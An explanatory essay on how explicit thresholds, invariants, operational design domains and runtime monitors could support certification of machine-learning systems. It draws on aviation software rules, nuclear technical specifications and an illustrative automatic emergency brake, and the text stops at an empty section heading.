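# Explicit thresholds and invariants in AI governance: what regulators and certifiers need in order to audit AI systems

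## Certification and declared limits: the background

A declared limit is a condition on an AI system that its developer writes down before anyone tests or uses the system. Some declared limits define a domain, meaning the conditions in which the system should work, such as certain roads or groups of patients. Others are thresholds, numbers that a failure rate or test score has to meet. An invariant is stricter because it must hold at every moment of operation, not only on average. Engineers have built aircraft, reactors and medical devices around limits like these for decades, and regulators have checked the products against them. Systems that learn their behaviour from data are now entering the same fields. Whether declared limits can also support the certification of these systems depends on who has to rely on the limits and what evidence they can get.

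### Who does what

The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has another firm develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. Regulators are public authorities that make and enforce binding rules. In the United States these include the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aircraft and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for reactors. Standards bodies are associations in which engineers and companies agree on technical documents, which often detail how to meet a rule. A standard has no legal force of its own, but it gains some when a regulator accepts it as a way to comply.

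In certification, a certifier examines a system and attests that it meets a set of requirements. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets the law. Depending on the product, the provider may run it alone or may have to bring in a third party. The FAA both writes rules and certifies aircraft. In the European Union, national authorities designate notified bodies, most of them private firms, to carry out third-party assessment of many products. Auditors have the narrower task of comparing records and working practice with stated criteria and reporting the discrepancies. They do not license anything, and a firm with perfect records can pass an audit even if its product is dangerous.

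Aviation certifiers assess a whole product in a particular use. Bloomfield and Rushby note in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that the FAA certifies airplanes, engines and propellers but never software by itself, because the hazards lie in the software's surroundings. In *ML meets aerospace* (2024), Luettig, Akhiat and Daw describe a test system, ADIMA, that uses neural networks to recognise which lamp or other device is connected to an aircraft's computer. The same approach requires the strictest level of assurance for emergency lighting but a much lower level for cabin lights.

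Certifiers in several industries ask for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, prefer the broader term "assurance case" and build it from claims, evidence and argument. For a car's brake, the top claim might be that the car will hit pedestrians no more often than a stated rate in city traffic. Lower claims would cover the camera, the software and the hydraulics, each supported by test records. The argument explains why those records are enough, which test reports alone do not do, and gives a sceptical reader specific steps to challenge.

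### How aviation software earns approval

According to Luettig and colleagues, approval of an airliner's software starts with safety engineers listing the ways each aircraft function can fail. The engineers grade each failure from catastrophic to harmless and set a maximum probability per flight hour, which is about one in a billion for catastrophic failures. The severity also determines a design assurance level, from A (most stringent) to E (least stringent), which sets how much evidence the developer must provide.

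The usual standard for the software itself is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its central requirement is traceability, a record that links every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For example, an autopilot might have to keep the aircraft within 100 feet of the altitude the pilot selects. Engineers break that requirement into smaller ones (how often to read the altimeter, how hard to correct an error of a given size) until a programmer can write code directly from them. They link each smaller requirement to the one it came from and to the lines of code that implement it. Testers write their tests from the requirements rather than the code, so that a mistake in the code doesn't become the expected result, and they record which requirement each test covers.

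The testers then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised, and they must explain any part that no test reached. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. At level A, the testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. An outsider can therefore ask why any line of code exists, or ask for proof that any requirement has been met.

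According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has been caused by a failure to verify software against its requirements, even though verification relies mostly on code review, static analysis and testing. Accidents have come from flaws in the requirements themselves. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control function MCAS took its input from a single sensor, and the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in that sensor. Tracing can show that software meets its requirements, but not whether the requirements are right. Declared limits have the same weakness, because each depends on the quality of the hazard analysis behind it.

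A learned model breaks the chain in the middle, because nobody writes the rule by which a neural network distinguishes a pedestrian from a lamp post. A training procedure adjusts the network's weights, often millions of numbers, until its answers on example images are mostly right. Engineers can trace the program that runs the network, since it is ordinary code. But the behaviour that matters depends on the weights, and nobody can read them as a list of requirements or point to the ones that mean "recognise a person in a wheelchair". The coverage check is also less useful. A typical network performs nearly the same arithmetic on every image, so a single photograph can exercise almost all the code while providing almost no evidence that the network works correctly.

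Requirements are also hard to specify. "Pedestrian", for example, has no definition precise enough for a programmer to work from, so the training images serve as the requirement. Luettig and colleagues conclude that current aerospace standards do not directly apply to such systems, because data specify the behaviour, the models are uncertain, and inspecting their internals reveals little. They consider it an open research question how to validate a requirement that exists only as data.

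Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that very high confidence in a system requires a near-complete understanding of how it works, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore recommend that designers trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with guards, which are simpler components that engineers can assure by conventional means. They contrast this with a "trustworthiness" approach, which tries to assure the model itself through careful training and examination, and they expect real systems to mix the two. With either approach, certifiers cannot trace a requirement to the model's weights, so they have to rely more on limits that people can check from outside.

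### An emergency brake and its four declarations

Consider a car with an automatic emergency brake. A camera feeds a neural network that detects pedestrians, and conventional software applies the brakes when a collision is near. With figures chosen purely for illustration, the provider might declare:

- Domain: streets with a speed limit of 50 km/h or less, the car travelling at 10 to 50 km/h, in daylight or under working street lights, with rain no heavier than 10 mm an hour. Engineers call this an operational design domain, or ODD.
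- Acceptance threshold: inside the domain, the system fails to brake in time in at most 1 of every 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian in the car's path.
- Invariant: whenever the detector reports a pedestrian less than 1.5 seconds from impact, the software commands full braking, and no other function in the car can cancel the command.
- Response: if something blocks the camera or the car leaves the domain, the system tells the driver within one second that automatic braking is off, and logs the event. If misses in service exceed 1 in 10,000 encounters, the provider informs the regulator within five working days and disables the function across the fleet until the certifier approves a corrected version.

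The response needs a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether a limit still holds. The fallback, the safe action when a limit has failed or is about to, is to switch off with a warning. The limit on the miss rate is a requirement the brake must meet before approval. It is also a trigger threshold in service, meaning that a duty applies once the fleet crosses it.

A declaration like this is usable only if the provider fixes it before testing. A provider that sees the results first can always choose a number that they satisfy, or narrow the domain to exclude the failures. The declaration also has to be measurable, so that two people with the same records reach the same verdict. For example, "more than 10 mm of rain an hour" leaves less room for dispute than "heavy rain". A named person or office must be responsible for the declaration, with the authority to switch the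 brake off across the fleet and the duty to answer for leaving it on. A breach must also have a consequence, because otherwise the declared limit is only a statistic.

### The precedent: technical specifications of nuclear plants

American reactors have run under declarations of this kind for more than half a century. The governing rule, section 50.36 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, dates from December 1968, and its current text is online as eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*. Applicants for a reactor operating licence must propose technical specifications, which set out the plant's operating limits, and must derive them from the safety analysis report, the study of how the plant would behave in an accident. They also submit a summary of the reasons for the limits. In an example from an NRC training text, the safety analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1325 pounds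 per square inch, so the specification sets a limit of 1325. Once the Commission approves the specifications, they become an attachment to the operating licence. That gives them legal force, which the agency's guidance documents lack, as NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* makes clear.

The most serious limits are the safety limits, which restrict process variables to protect the physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down, notify the Commission, find the cause and record what will prevent it happening again. The operator cannot restart the reactor until the Commission authorises it.

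Limiting safety system settings are the values at which automatic protection acts to keep a plant from reaching its safety limits. The rule requires the licensee to choose each setting so that the automatic action corrects the situation before a variable, such as pressure, reaches its limit. The licensee must justify the margin between the setting and the limit. The licensee must also report any failure of the automatic system, even if the pressure never changed.

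Limiting conditions for operation concern equipment. They state the lowest level of function or performance at which the plant may safely run. Under four criteria in eCFR, a reactor must have such a condition for:

1. control-room instruments that detect serious degradation of the coolant pressure boundary;
2. any variable, design feature or operating restriction that the accident analysis takes as its starting point;
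3. equipment on which the main response to a design-basis accident depends;
4. anything that operating experience or probabilistic risk assessment has shown to be significant for public safety.

The Commission set out these criteria in a 1993 policy statement and wrote them into the rule in 1995. The criteria determine which of the many measurable things in a plant need a binding limit. The fourth allows new limits to be added based on experience, including limits the designers did not think of. The standard list for Westinghouse plants ranges from core reactivity to the ice condenser doors.

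When a plant fails to meet a limiting condition, the operator must shut the reactor down or follow the remedial action that the specifications allow. Those actions come with deadlines. A standard specification from the NRC (2001) covers the coolant loops of a plant in mode 3, with the reactor shut down but still hot:

| Condition | Required action | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One coolant loop inoperable | Restore the loop | 72 hours |
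| Loop still inoperable after that | Bring the plant to mode 4, a cooler state | 12 hours |
| Both loops inoperable, or the required loop not running | Stop adding coolant with too little boron (which absorbs neutrons) and start restoring a loop | Immediately |

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* illustrates the same grading with emergency diesel generators. A plant might run indefinitely with two or more available and for seven days with one, and might have to shut down within 12 hours with none. The deadlines follow from the design principle that no single failure should defeat a safety system, which the NRC preserves by requiring every redundant component to be operable. A plant that has lost its spare is still safe for the moment, but one more failure would leave it unprotected, so it may run that way only for a limited time.

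More exactly, the deadline starts "upon discovery" of the failure, according to NRC's *Limiting Condition for Operation (LCO) Applicability*. Surveillance requirements (the tests, calibrations and inspections that show whether the limits still hold) therefore matter a good deal. A generator that operators test once a month could be broken for weeks before any deadline starts, so the interval between tests is as much a part of the limit as the numerical value. The specifications also cover design features, such as materials, whose alteration would affect safety, and administrative controls such as record-keeping and audit. The newer framework for commercial plants keeps limiting conditions and surveillance. eCFR's *§ 53.710 Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components* also requires the licensee to identify who in its organisation has authority to change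 the plant's configuration.

The NRC is rewriting much of its rulebook under a presidential order of May 2025. The summary of its main proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (July 2026), does not list Section 50.36 among the major provisions. However, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the proposal would let applicants offer their own risk-informed acceptance criteria in place of prescriptive ones, many of which are fixed temperatures, pressures or doses. On the same day, the NRC proposed replacing the duty to keep radiation exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable" with a framework that relies on explicit numerical limits, because officials thought the old duty had led to open-ended and subjective demands. A September proposal, summarised in gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*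 (2026), would revise the reporting of non-emergency events and cut routine record-keeping. The duties that follow a breach may therefore change sooner than the limits.

### What carries over to learned systems

Much of the form of nuclear plant rules would carry over to a car's neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby treat both reactor protection envelopes and the operational design domains (ODDs) of cars as regions of operation within which a system stays safe. A protection envelope constrains pressure, temperature, neutron flux and flow, so the operator doesn't need to sense the core in detail. That is an attractive model for certifying a network whose weights nobody can interpret. The emergency brake could have a limiting condition that requires a clean camera, a surveillance schedule for the monitor that checks it, a deadline for repair, and a named person who is the only one allowed to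 release new weights to the fleet. The rule that a plant restarts only with the regulator's permission would apply almost unchanged to a withdrawn software version.

The analogy is weakest on measurement. A pressure gauge works whether or not anyone understands the core. The brake has no comparable gauge for pedestrians, because only the learned detector can identify them, and its reliability is in question. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the car can hit them without violating the invariant, and the log will show nothing unusual. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that guards for such systems are hard to build without relying on AI to perceive the surroundings.

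The numerical limits are also based on different evidence. An engineer can use physics and materials testing to calculate how much margin a coolant pressure setting leaves, given the strength of the vessel. The provider of an AI system has no comparable way to calculate how 10 mm of rain affects the rate at which a network misses pedestrians. It has to find that relation by testing, and the relation may change when the network is next trained.

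Redundancy also needs rethinking, because two copies of one network will miss the same pedestrian in the same image, while two diesel generators seldom fail for the same reason at the same moment. Luettig and colleagues encountered this problem in their emergency-lighting design and concluded that parts of the design needed redundant components of different kinds.

Reactors and cars also differ in their fallback when they reach a limit. A reactor can shut down into a safer state, supervised by trained operators. A car that switches off its automatic emergency braking at dusk becomes no safer, because avoiding a pedestrian then depends on a driver who has no special training and may have missed the warning.

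## The domain in which a safety claim holds

A certifier can't interpret the emergency brake's limit of one missed pedestrian in 10,000 encounters until the provider states the domain, meaning where and when those encounters take place. The same detector might miss one pedestrian in 50,000 at noon and one in 200 on an unlit road in the rain, and the provider could honestly report either figure.

### Four notions that people confuse

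The intended purpose is what the provider sells the product for, in this case helping an attentive driver avoid pedestrians in town. It covers the task, the user and the uses that the provider rules out. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (European Union Aviation Safety Agency, 2026) suggests that regulators ask early on what task a system supports, which decisions it may influence and what nobody should use it for. A taxi company that lets its drivers read messages at the wheel because the cars brake by themselves is using the cars outside their intended purpose, even when the speed, light and rain are all within their limits.

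The operational domain is the set of conditions in which the whole car, including its sensors, brakes and driver, should work. Carmakers call this the operational design domain (ODD). EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning (2024) uses "operational domain" for the whole system and "ODD" for the learned component alone, so a certifier who moves between cars and aviation can easily misread a document. EASA added the component's ODD because the system-level description lacks the detail that engineers need to choose training data. A type of street and a rainfall rate are enough for a driver, but the people who collect images for the detector also need to know how small a pedestrian can appear and how much of the lens raindrops may cover.

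In a robustness test, engineers take an input that the network handles correctly, apply a set of disturbances to it and see whether the answer changes. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues (2024), in *MLEAP Final Report*, distinguish disturbances of single pixels, objects, scenes and whole scenarios. They found that engineers can verify most robustness properties only around particular inputs. For example, a proof might cover one photograph of a pedestrian and every version of it that is up to 5% darker, but not other photographs, so a detector can pass many such tests and still fail at dusk.

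These distinctions affect who is responsible for an accident. If the driver was asleep, the driver was using the car outside its intended purpose. If the car was doing 70 km/h, it was outside its operational domain. But suppose a parked van hid all but the pedestrian's head, and the provider had trained the detector only on people who were at least half visible. Then the car was inside its operational domain, but the detector was outside its own ODD. That mismatch is the provider's mistake, and a certifier could have found it in the documentation.

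A written domain also helps anyone who audits the system in service. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that auditors who limit an audit to use "within reason" must first decide what is reasonable. Large audits also need software to filter out records outside their scope, and the filter can make errors. If the provider fixed the domain in advance, the auditor at least has a rule for the filter.

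### An ODD for the emergency brake

The table below gives the brake's domain as ranges for the car and for its detector. The figures are illustrative, like those in the original declaration.

| Attribute | Whole car (operational domain) | Detector (component ODD) | What measures it on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Streets with a limit of 50 km/h or less; no tunnels | The same streets, with parked cars, trees and shop fronts in the background | Satellite position and map |
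| Speed | 10 to 50 km/h | Motion blur of up to 3 pixels | Wheel sensors |
| Light | Daylight or working street lights | 5 to 100,000 lux at the road surface | Camera exposure, indirectly |
| Rain | Up to 10 mm an hour; no snow | Up to 10 mm an hour, with drops covering at most 5% of the image | Windscreen sensor, indirectly |
| Pedestrian | Anyone in the car's path | 30 to 570 pixels high, at least half visible | Only the detector itself |

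The pixel heights follow from the invariant of full braking at 1.5 seconds from impact, a distance of about 4 metres at 10 km/h and 21 metres at 50 km/h. The detector has to recognise people before that point, so the provider might require it to work from 4 to 40 metres. If the camera has a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a one-metre-tall child appears 30 pixels high at 40 metres, and a 1.9-metre adult appears 570 pixels high at 4 metres.

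### Deriving the component's ODD

EASA sets objectives for both descriptions but does not prescribe a method for meeting them. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have proposed one, first in Werner's master's thesis, *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025), and then in a shorter journal article by Werner, Christensen and colleagues, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). Their test case is PYCASX, an open-source program that advises pilots on how to avoid another aircraft. It uses neural networks to compress tables of advice that are too large for certified aircraft computers.

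The developers begin with a concept of operations, which describes in nontechnical language the users, their tasks, and what the system can and cannot do. It must include scenarios outside the system's designed conditions to show the fallback. For PYCASX, the concept assumes that both aircraft broadcast their position by radio and that pilots check whether advice is safe before following it.

The developers write the operational domain from the concept of operations. They sort conditions into scenery (anything fixed in place), environment (such as weather and radio links) and dynamic elements (everything that moves, including the aircraft itself). They list the conditions in a table whose format comes from ISO 34503, a standard for road vehicles. Each row gives an attribute, its range and its unit, and marks it as included or excluded. The developers then consult existing standards and experts,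 and revise the concept of operations whenever they find a new condition. The PYCASX table has 37 rows, one of which limits altitude to between 10,000 and 66,000 feet.

Next they split the system into functions that cannot be split further, and mark the ones that a learned component performs. In PYCASX, the learned component only chooses the advice, while conventional equipment senses positions and displays the result. In the emergency brake, the learned component would recognise pedestrians.

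Most of the work is in the fourth step, where the developers derive an ODD for each learned component. For every row of the operational domain, they ask whether the condition matters to that component, and whether it limits a physical range or affects how often different values occur. For the network that gives vertical advice, they drop latitude and longitude but keep flight rules, because flight rules affect how other aircraft behave.

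The developers then translate the remaining rows into what the network receives. This network uses the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, not their absolute altitudes. If each can climb or descend at 5,000 feet a minute, together they can close a gap of 10,000 feet in the network's 60-second look-ahead period, so the range runs from −10,000 to 10,000 feet. The developers add sensor properties, concepts specific to the field, and anything existing data sets reveal. Experts review the result for correctness and completeness. Finally, the ODD guides the choice of the network's inputs.

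The component's table has two columns that the system's table lacks, one for the sensor that supplies each value and one for the distribution of values. EASA requires the distribution because any estimate of how a network will perform on new data assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the old data.

Werner and colleagues considered eleven EASA requirements and judged eight fully met and three partly met. The main benefit for a certifier is being able to trace each row of the component's ODD to a row of the operational domain or to a recorded reason. An ODD that the MLEAP project had written for a similar system consisted of six numerical ranges and did not mention the type of aircraft. Helicopters could therefore have entered the training data, and a monitor based on that ODD would not have checked for them.

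The finished tables also contain some odd entries. The vertical network's ODD sets both the pilot's reaction time and the satellite positioning error to zero. Werner and colleagues took the reaction time from earlier research, but a literal zero puts every real flight outside the ODD, because the concept of operations has pilots check the advice before acting. The operational domain excludes "any" adverse weather without defining "adverse". The distribution column is blank except where a value is constant, because the developers can complete it only after collecting data. None of this would be acceptable in a certified product, but an auditor can find every one of these problems by reading the tables, which is a good argument for the format.

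### Showing that the data fill the domain

Once engineers have an ODD, they know what data to collect. They then have to show that the data are complete, meaning that every relevant part of the domain appears, and representative, meaning that each part appears about as often as it will in service. From 2022 to 2024, Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for practical ways to show this in the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project, which EASA managed. They tried methods first on small practice data sets, then on larger familiar ones, and finally on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, spotting damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

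Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, but no tool they tested could isolate even a subset of them. Almost no tools exist for the purpose, so engineers have to build indicators from more general measures, such as entropy or the similarity between samples, and experts have to interpret the results. The methods gave useful information about tables and images but little about speech. Two of the three partners sell services or software in this field, so they had no obvious reason to understate what the tools can do.

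Better tools will not remove all of this difficulty. Measuring what share of a phenomenon a data set covers requires knowing the phenomenon's full extent and how often each form of it occurs. This is feasible for altitude differences, which have a bounded range, but not for the appearance of pedestrians, because nobody has a list of all the ways a pedestrian can look.

Completeness and representativeness also conflict. Suppose a child crossing in heavy rain under street lights accounts for one encounter in 50,000. A representative collection of a million encounters would contain about 20 such cases, probably too few for the detector to learn from. Engineers can add several thousand more, but the collection then no longer matches real traffic, so they must weight the cases by their real frequency to calculate the miss rate in traffic. Galibert and colleagues want the ODD to set expectations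 for this trade-off and developers to document and justify their choice. No test yet settles whether that choice is right, so a certifier has to judge the written justification.

### Where the ranges fall short

A system can't directly measure some of the conditions in its ODD. Werner and colleagues give the example of weather in an image, which affects the network only indirectly but belongs in the ODD because the training data must include it. The car can't directly measure rainfall for the brake's rain limit either, because a windscreen sensor responds to water on the glass, which also depends on the car's speed and the wipers. The provider could restate the limit in terms the car can measure, for instance by switching the brake off when the wipers reach their fastest setting, and then show by testing that this happens before the rain reaches 10 mm an hour. Otherwise, it should state that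 the limit describes the approval tests and is not enforced on the road.

Rare combinations are a problem even when a sensor covers every attribute. A provider that includes a range in the DLR format claims that the system works for every combination with the other included ranges. The table has no conditional entries, so a provider could not specify a limit of 50 km/h in dry daylight but 30 km/h in rain at night. Seven attributes with ten steps each give ten million combinations, so a provider could test all 70 steps separately without ever testing a fast car, heavy rain and a half-hidden child together.

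Five of the same DLR researchers measured how large this gap can be in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). They divided the inputs of a collision-avoidance network into bins: 100 for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the time remaining and 9 for the previous advice. That makes 55,296,000 combinations, which they cut to 192,000 by keeping the other aircraft in level flight and leaving out the previous advice.

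Physical limits ruled out more combinations. An aircraft limited to 3,200 feet a minute can climb or descend at most 533 feet in 10 seconds. If the other aircraft is more than 633 feet above or below it with 10 seconds left, the two cannot come within the 100 feet that counts as a near collision. After also dropping pairs of aircraft that were moving apart, the team had 76,416 combinations left. Their existing data, 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, covered 2,001 of them, or 2.62%.

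Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, so the low figure does not discredit the network. But it shows that a certifier should not treat the size of a data set as evidence of coverage. The method also lists every missing combination, so engineers can write new tests for them and an auditor can check the list line by line.

The reduction is more questionable than the count. Stefani and colleagues argue that it discards no combination relevant to safety, and the altitude bound supports this as long as the other aircraft stays level. But most of the reduction came from assuming level flight and ignoring earlier advice, and real aircraft climb and descend. Aircraft that are moving apart can also turn back towards each other, perhaps because the system itself gave bad advice. Stefani and colleagues state that coverage is necessary but not sufficient, since a combination counts as covered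 if it contains a single data point, even if the network gave the wrong answer there.

A new kind of object can appear while every attribute in the table stays within its range. A person on an electric scooter might be 200 pixels high, fully visible, in daylight and on a permitted street, yet the detector's training data may include no scooter riders. Under the DLR format, developers assume that an attribute missing from the table has no effect on the system, and they are supposed to validate that assumption afterwards. They can only do this for attributes they have thought of, so they have to rely on incident reports and regular revisions of the table for the rest.

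A gradual change in the mix of inputs can break a safety claim even if no single input looks unusual. Suppose the provider has since added scooter riders to its training data and counts them as pedestrians. The detector misses one walker in 20,000 but one rider in 1,000. When riders make up 1% of encounters, the overall miss rate is about 1 in 17,000, well within the declared limit of 1 in 10,000. At 10% it is about 1 in 6,900. The miss rate exceeds the limit once riders reach roughly 5% of encounters, although neither the software nor the car's permitted ranges have changed. Someone therefore has to compare the distribution column with fleet data at regular intervals.

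Vadlamani and colleagues propose auditing deployed systems by statistically estimating the risk that a system is violating a stated constraint. They list drift and missing ground truth among the obstacles. Missing ground truth is the more serious of the two for the brake. The car can count the riders it detects, but it has no record of those it missed unless another sensor, a crash report or a person reviewing video supplies one. The estimate of how common riders have become may therefore be too low for the group that the detector handles worst.

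### Noticing that the system has left its domain

The simplest monitor is a range check, in which ordinary software compares a measured value with its limit. According to Torens and Gupta (2025), certification guidance requires monitoring environmental conditions during operation and checking that they match the training data. They give flying only between 10 am and 2 pm as one example of an operating constraint. Time of day is only a rough substitute for a light reading, but it is easy to check. For the brake, range checks would work well for speed and road type, less well for light and rain, and not at all for scooters.

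An out-of-distribution detector is meant to catch unfamiliar inputs, including ones that pass every range check. It scores each input by how much it differs from the training data, for example by measuring the distance to the most similar training images in the network's internal representation, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a cut-off. Engineers can use familiar images to set the cut-off so that, say, 1% of them cause a false alarm. They cannot set it to catch a chosen share of unfamiliar inputs, because nobody has a sample of everything unfamiliar.

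A published catch rate applies only to the images from outside the domain that the testers chose. A detector that catches 95% of snow scenes may catch far fewer people in carnival costume. Detection also depends on the choice of representation. Stefani and colleagues note that inputs with different meanings may end up close together inside a network, and a detector that measures distances there would not flag them.

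The third option is abstention, in which the network gives no answer when its confidence falls below a set level. This is easy to add, since most networks already produce a confidence score. But the score comes from the same training as the answers, and a network can be highly confident about an image unlike any in its training data. Abstention also suits some tasks better than others. A network that sorts X-rays can pass a doubtful one to a doctor, but the brake's detector reports only the pedestrians it finds, so when it misses someone completely there may be no low score to act on. Unlike monitors that guard a physical property such as distance, all of these methods check only whether the conditions or the input seem familiar, which is at best indirect evidence that the answer is right.

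Even a good monitor will raise mostly false alarms if the system seldom leaves its domain. Take a monitor that catches 95% of outside inputs and raises a false alarm on 1% of inside ones, and suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is outside:

| Per million inputs | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Inside the domain | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

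Of the 10,940 alarms, 950 (about 9%) are correct. Catching every input outside the domain would barely raise that share, since 1,000 correct alarms out of 10,990 is still about 9%. To make half of the alarms correct, the engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%. The absence of an alarm is still informative, because only about 1 in 20,000 inputs that raise no alarm is outside the domain, compared with 1 in 1,000 overall.

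Whether it is acceptable for only 9% of alarms to be correct depends on what follows an alarm. If an alarm only saves the image for an engineer to look at later, ten wasted images for each useful one may be acceptable. If it switches the brake off and warns the driver, the driver will soon learn to ignore the warning, and the brake will often be off on streets where it works. A provider that declares "95% detection" should therefore also have to declare the false-alarm rate, the expected share of inputs from outside the domain and the action that follows an alarm.

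If a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1% per image and the camera takes 30 images a second, it will produce a false alarm about every three seconds. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts. But successive images are nearly identical, so a reflection that causes a false alarm on one will probably cause another on the next. Three false alarms in a row are therefore much more likely than the one in a million expected if errors were independent. Waiting longer helps, but the brake's declaration allows only one second between leaving the domain and warning the driver, so the monitor has at most 30 images to use.

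## Acceptance thresholds: which number, and who chooses it

A provider that allows its emergency braking system to miss one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters has to explain why it did not choose one in 1,000 or one in a million. It cannot simply copy a figure from another industry, because figures that look alike often measure different things.

### Rates of harm, scores and triggers

An acceptance threshold can be a tolerable rate of harm, which is a limit on injuries or deaths per hour, kilometre or year of use. It can also be a performance score, which is the share of test cases the system gets right. Crossing a trigger threshold only obliges somebody to act, and the system may still turn out to be acceptable.

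The brake's limit applies to a performance score, and engineers need more than the detector's test results to convert that score into a rate of harm. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the car's path once in 100 hours of town driving, the driver fails to react in 1 of 100 such cases, and the brake misses 1 in 10,000. If the driver and the brake fail independently, the car hits a pedestrian about once in 100 million hours. But darkness and rain impair both. If the brake misses 1 in 500 of the cases in which the driver fails to react, the car hits a pedestrian once in 5 million hours, which is twenty times as often, and the brake may still meet its declared limit.

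### Where one in a billion comes from

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on aircraft systems, includes a history of aviation's limit of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour for each catastrophic failure. In the 1960s, the British officials who certified Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10% of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems. Catastrophes caused by system design should therefore happen, in total, less than once in 10 million flight hours.

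Analysing every hazard to check that total proved impractical. The officials therefore assumed that an airliner has no more than 100 system failures that could cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share of the allowance:

- 10⁻⁶ severe accidents per hour × 10% from systems = 10⁻⁷ per hour
- 10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each

Both the 10% and the 100 were rough assumptions. An aircraft with 300 such failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, would carry three times the intended risk. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record in service.

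The calculation is only part of the requirement. Under the fail-safe principle, no single failure, however improbable, may cause a catastrophe. The FAA's guidance also restricts combinations of failures that begin with a hidden fault. In one worked example, a catastrophe requires two failures with a joint probability of one in a billion. The design still does not meet the requirement, because one of the faults could go unnoticed for 1,000 hours and its probability is 4 in 1,000, above the permitted maximum of 1 in 1,000.

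The agency applies its probability figures only to what it calls "statistically controllable" hazards, such as components that break at a known rate. A neural network that misses a child in the rain has not broken, and it will probably miss the child every time it processes the same image. A provider that promises 10⁻⁹ for a network is therefore using the figure without the engineering that supports it.

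### Industrial plants and driverless vehicles

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic safety functions in industry, such as a valve that cuts off the fuel to a furnace. It divides them into four safety integrity levels:

| Level | Probability of failing when needed (functions needed at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (functions needed more often or continuously) |
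|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers choose the level by working back from the hazard. Suppose a furnace without protection would explode once in 10 years, and its owner will tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years. The valve may then fail at most once in every 500 times the furnace needs it, which puts it in level 2. The standard sets the range of failure probabilities for each level, but the owner or a regulator has to choose the tolerable rate of explosions. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) points out that engineers must fix the level before they design the system, because it determines what evidence they must produce. As in aviation, the probabilities apply to hardware that fails at random. For software, the standard prescribes development methods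 that become stricter with each level.

The European Commission gives a figure for fully automated vehicles in a footnote to Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs their approval in the EU. The figure is an "indicative" criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation that "could be considered" for bringing such vehicles to market. The Commission drew it from accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Under the main text, the manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria. It may use other metrics and methods under the footnote if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable compared with similar transport. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 but left both passages unchanged (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, 2026).

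The figure allows one death in 10 million hours. The EU limits most driverless vehicle types to 1,500 registrations a year each. At that death rate, 1,500 vehicles each running 3,000 hours a year would cause about one death every two years, and a million vehicles used as heavily would cause 300 deaths a year. A regulator might accept the first outcome and not the second, although the rate per hour is the same.

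Comparing the road figure directly with aviation's 10⁻⁹, which is a hundred times stricter, is misleading because the aviation figure applies to only one failure condition. The total for all failure conditions is 10⁻⁷ catastrophes per hour. Each catastrophe could kill everyone on board, so for an aircraft carrying 150 people, that total allows up to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per flight hour, or 150 times the road figure. Per passenger-hour, the limit is 10⁻⁷, the same as the road figure. A provider can make almost any system look strict or lax by choosing the unit, so the declaration should state the unit.

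### Four choices behind "accurate enough"

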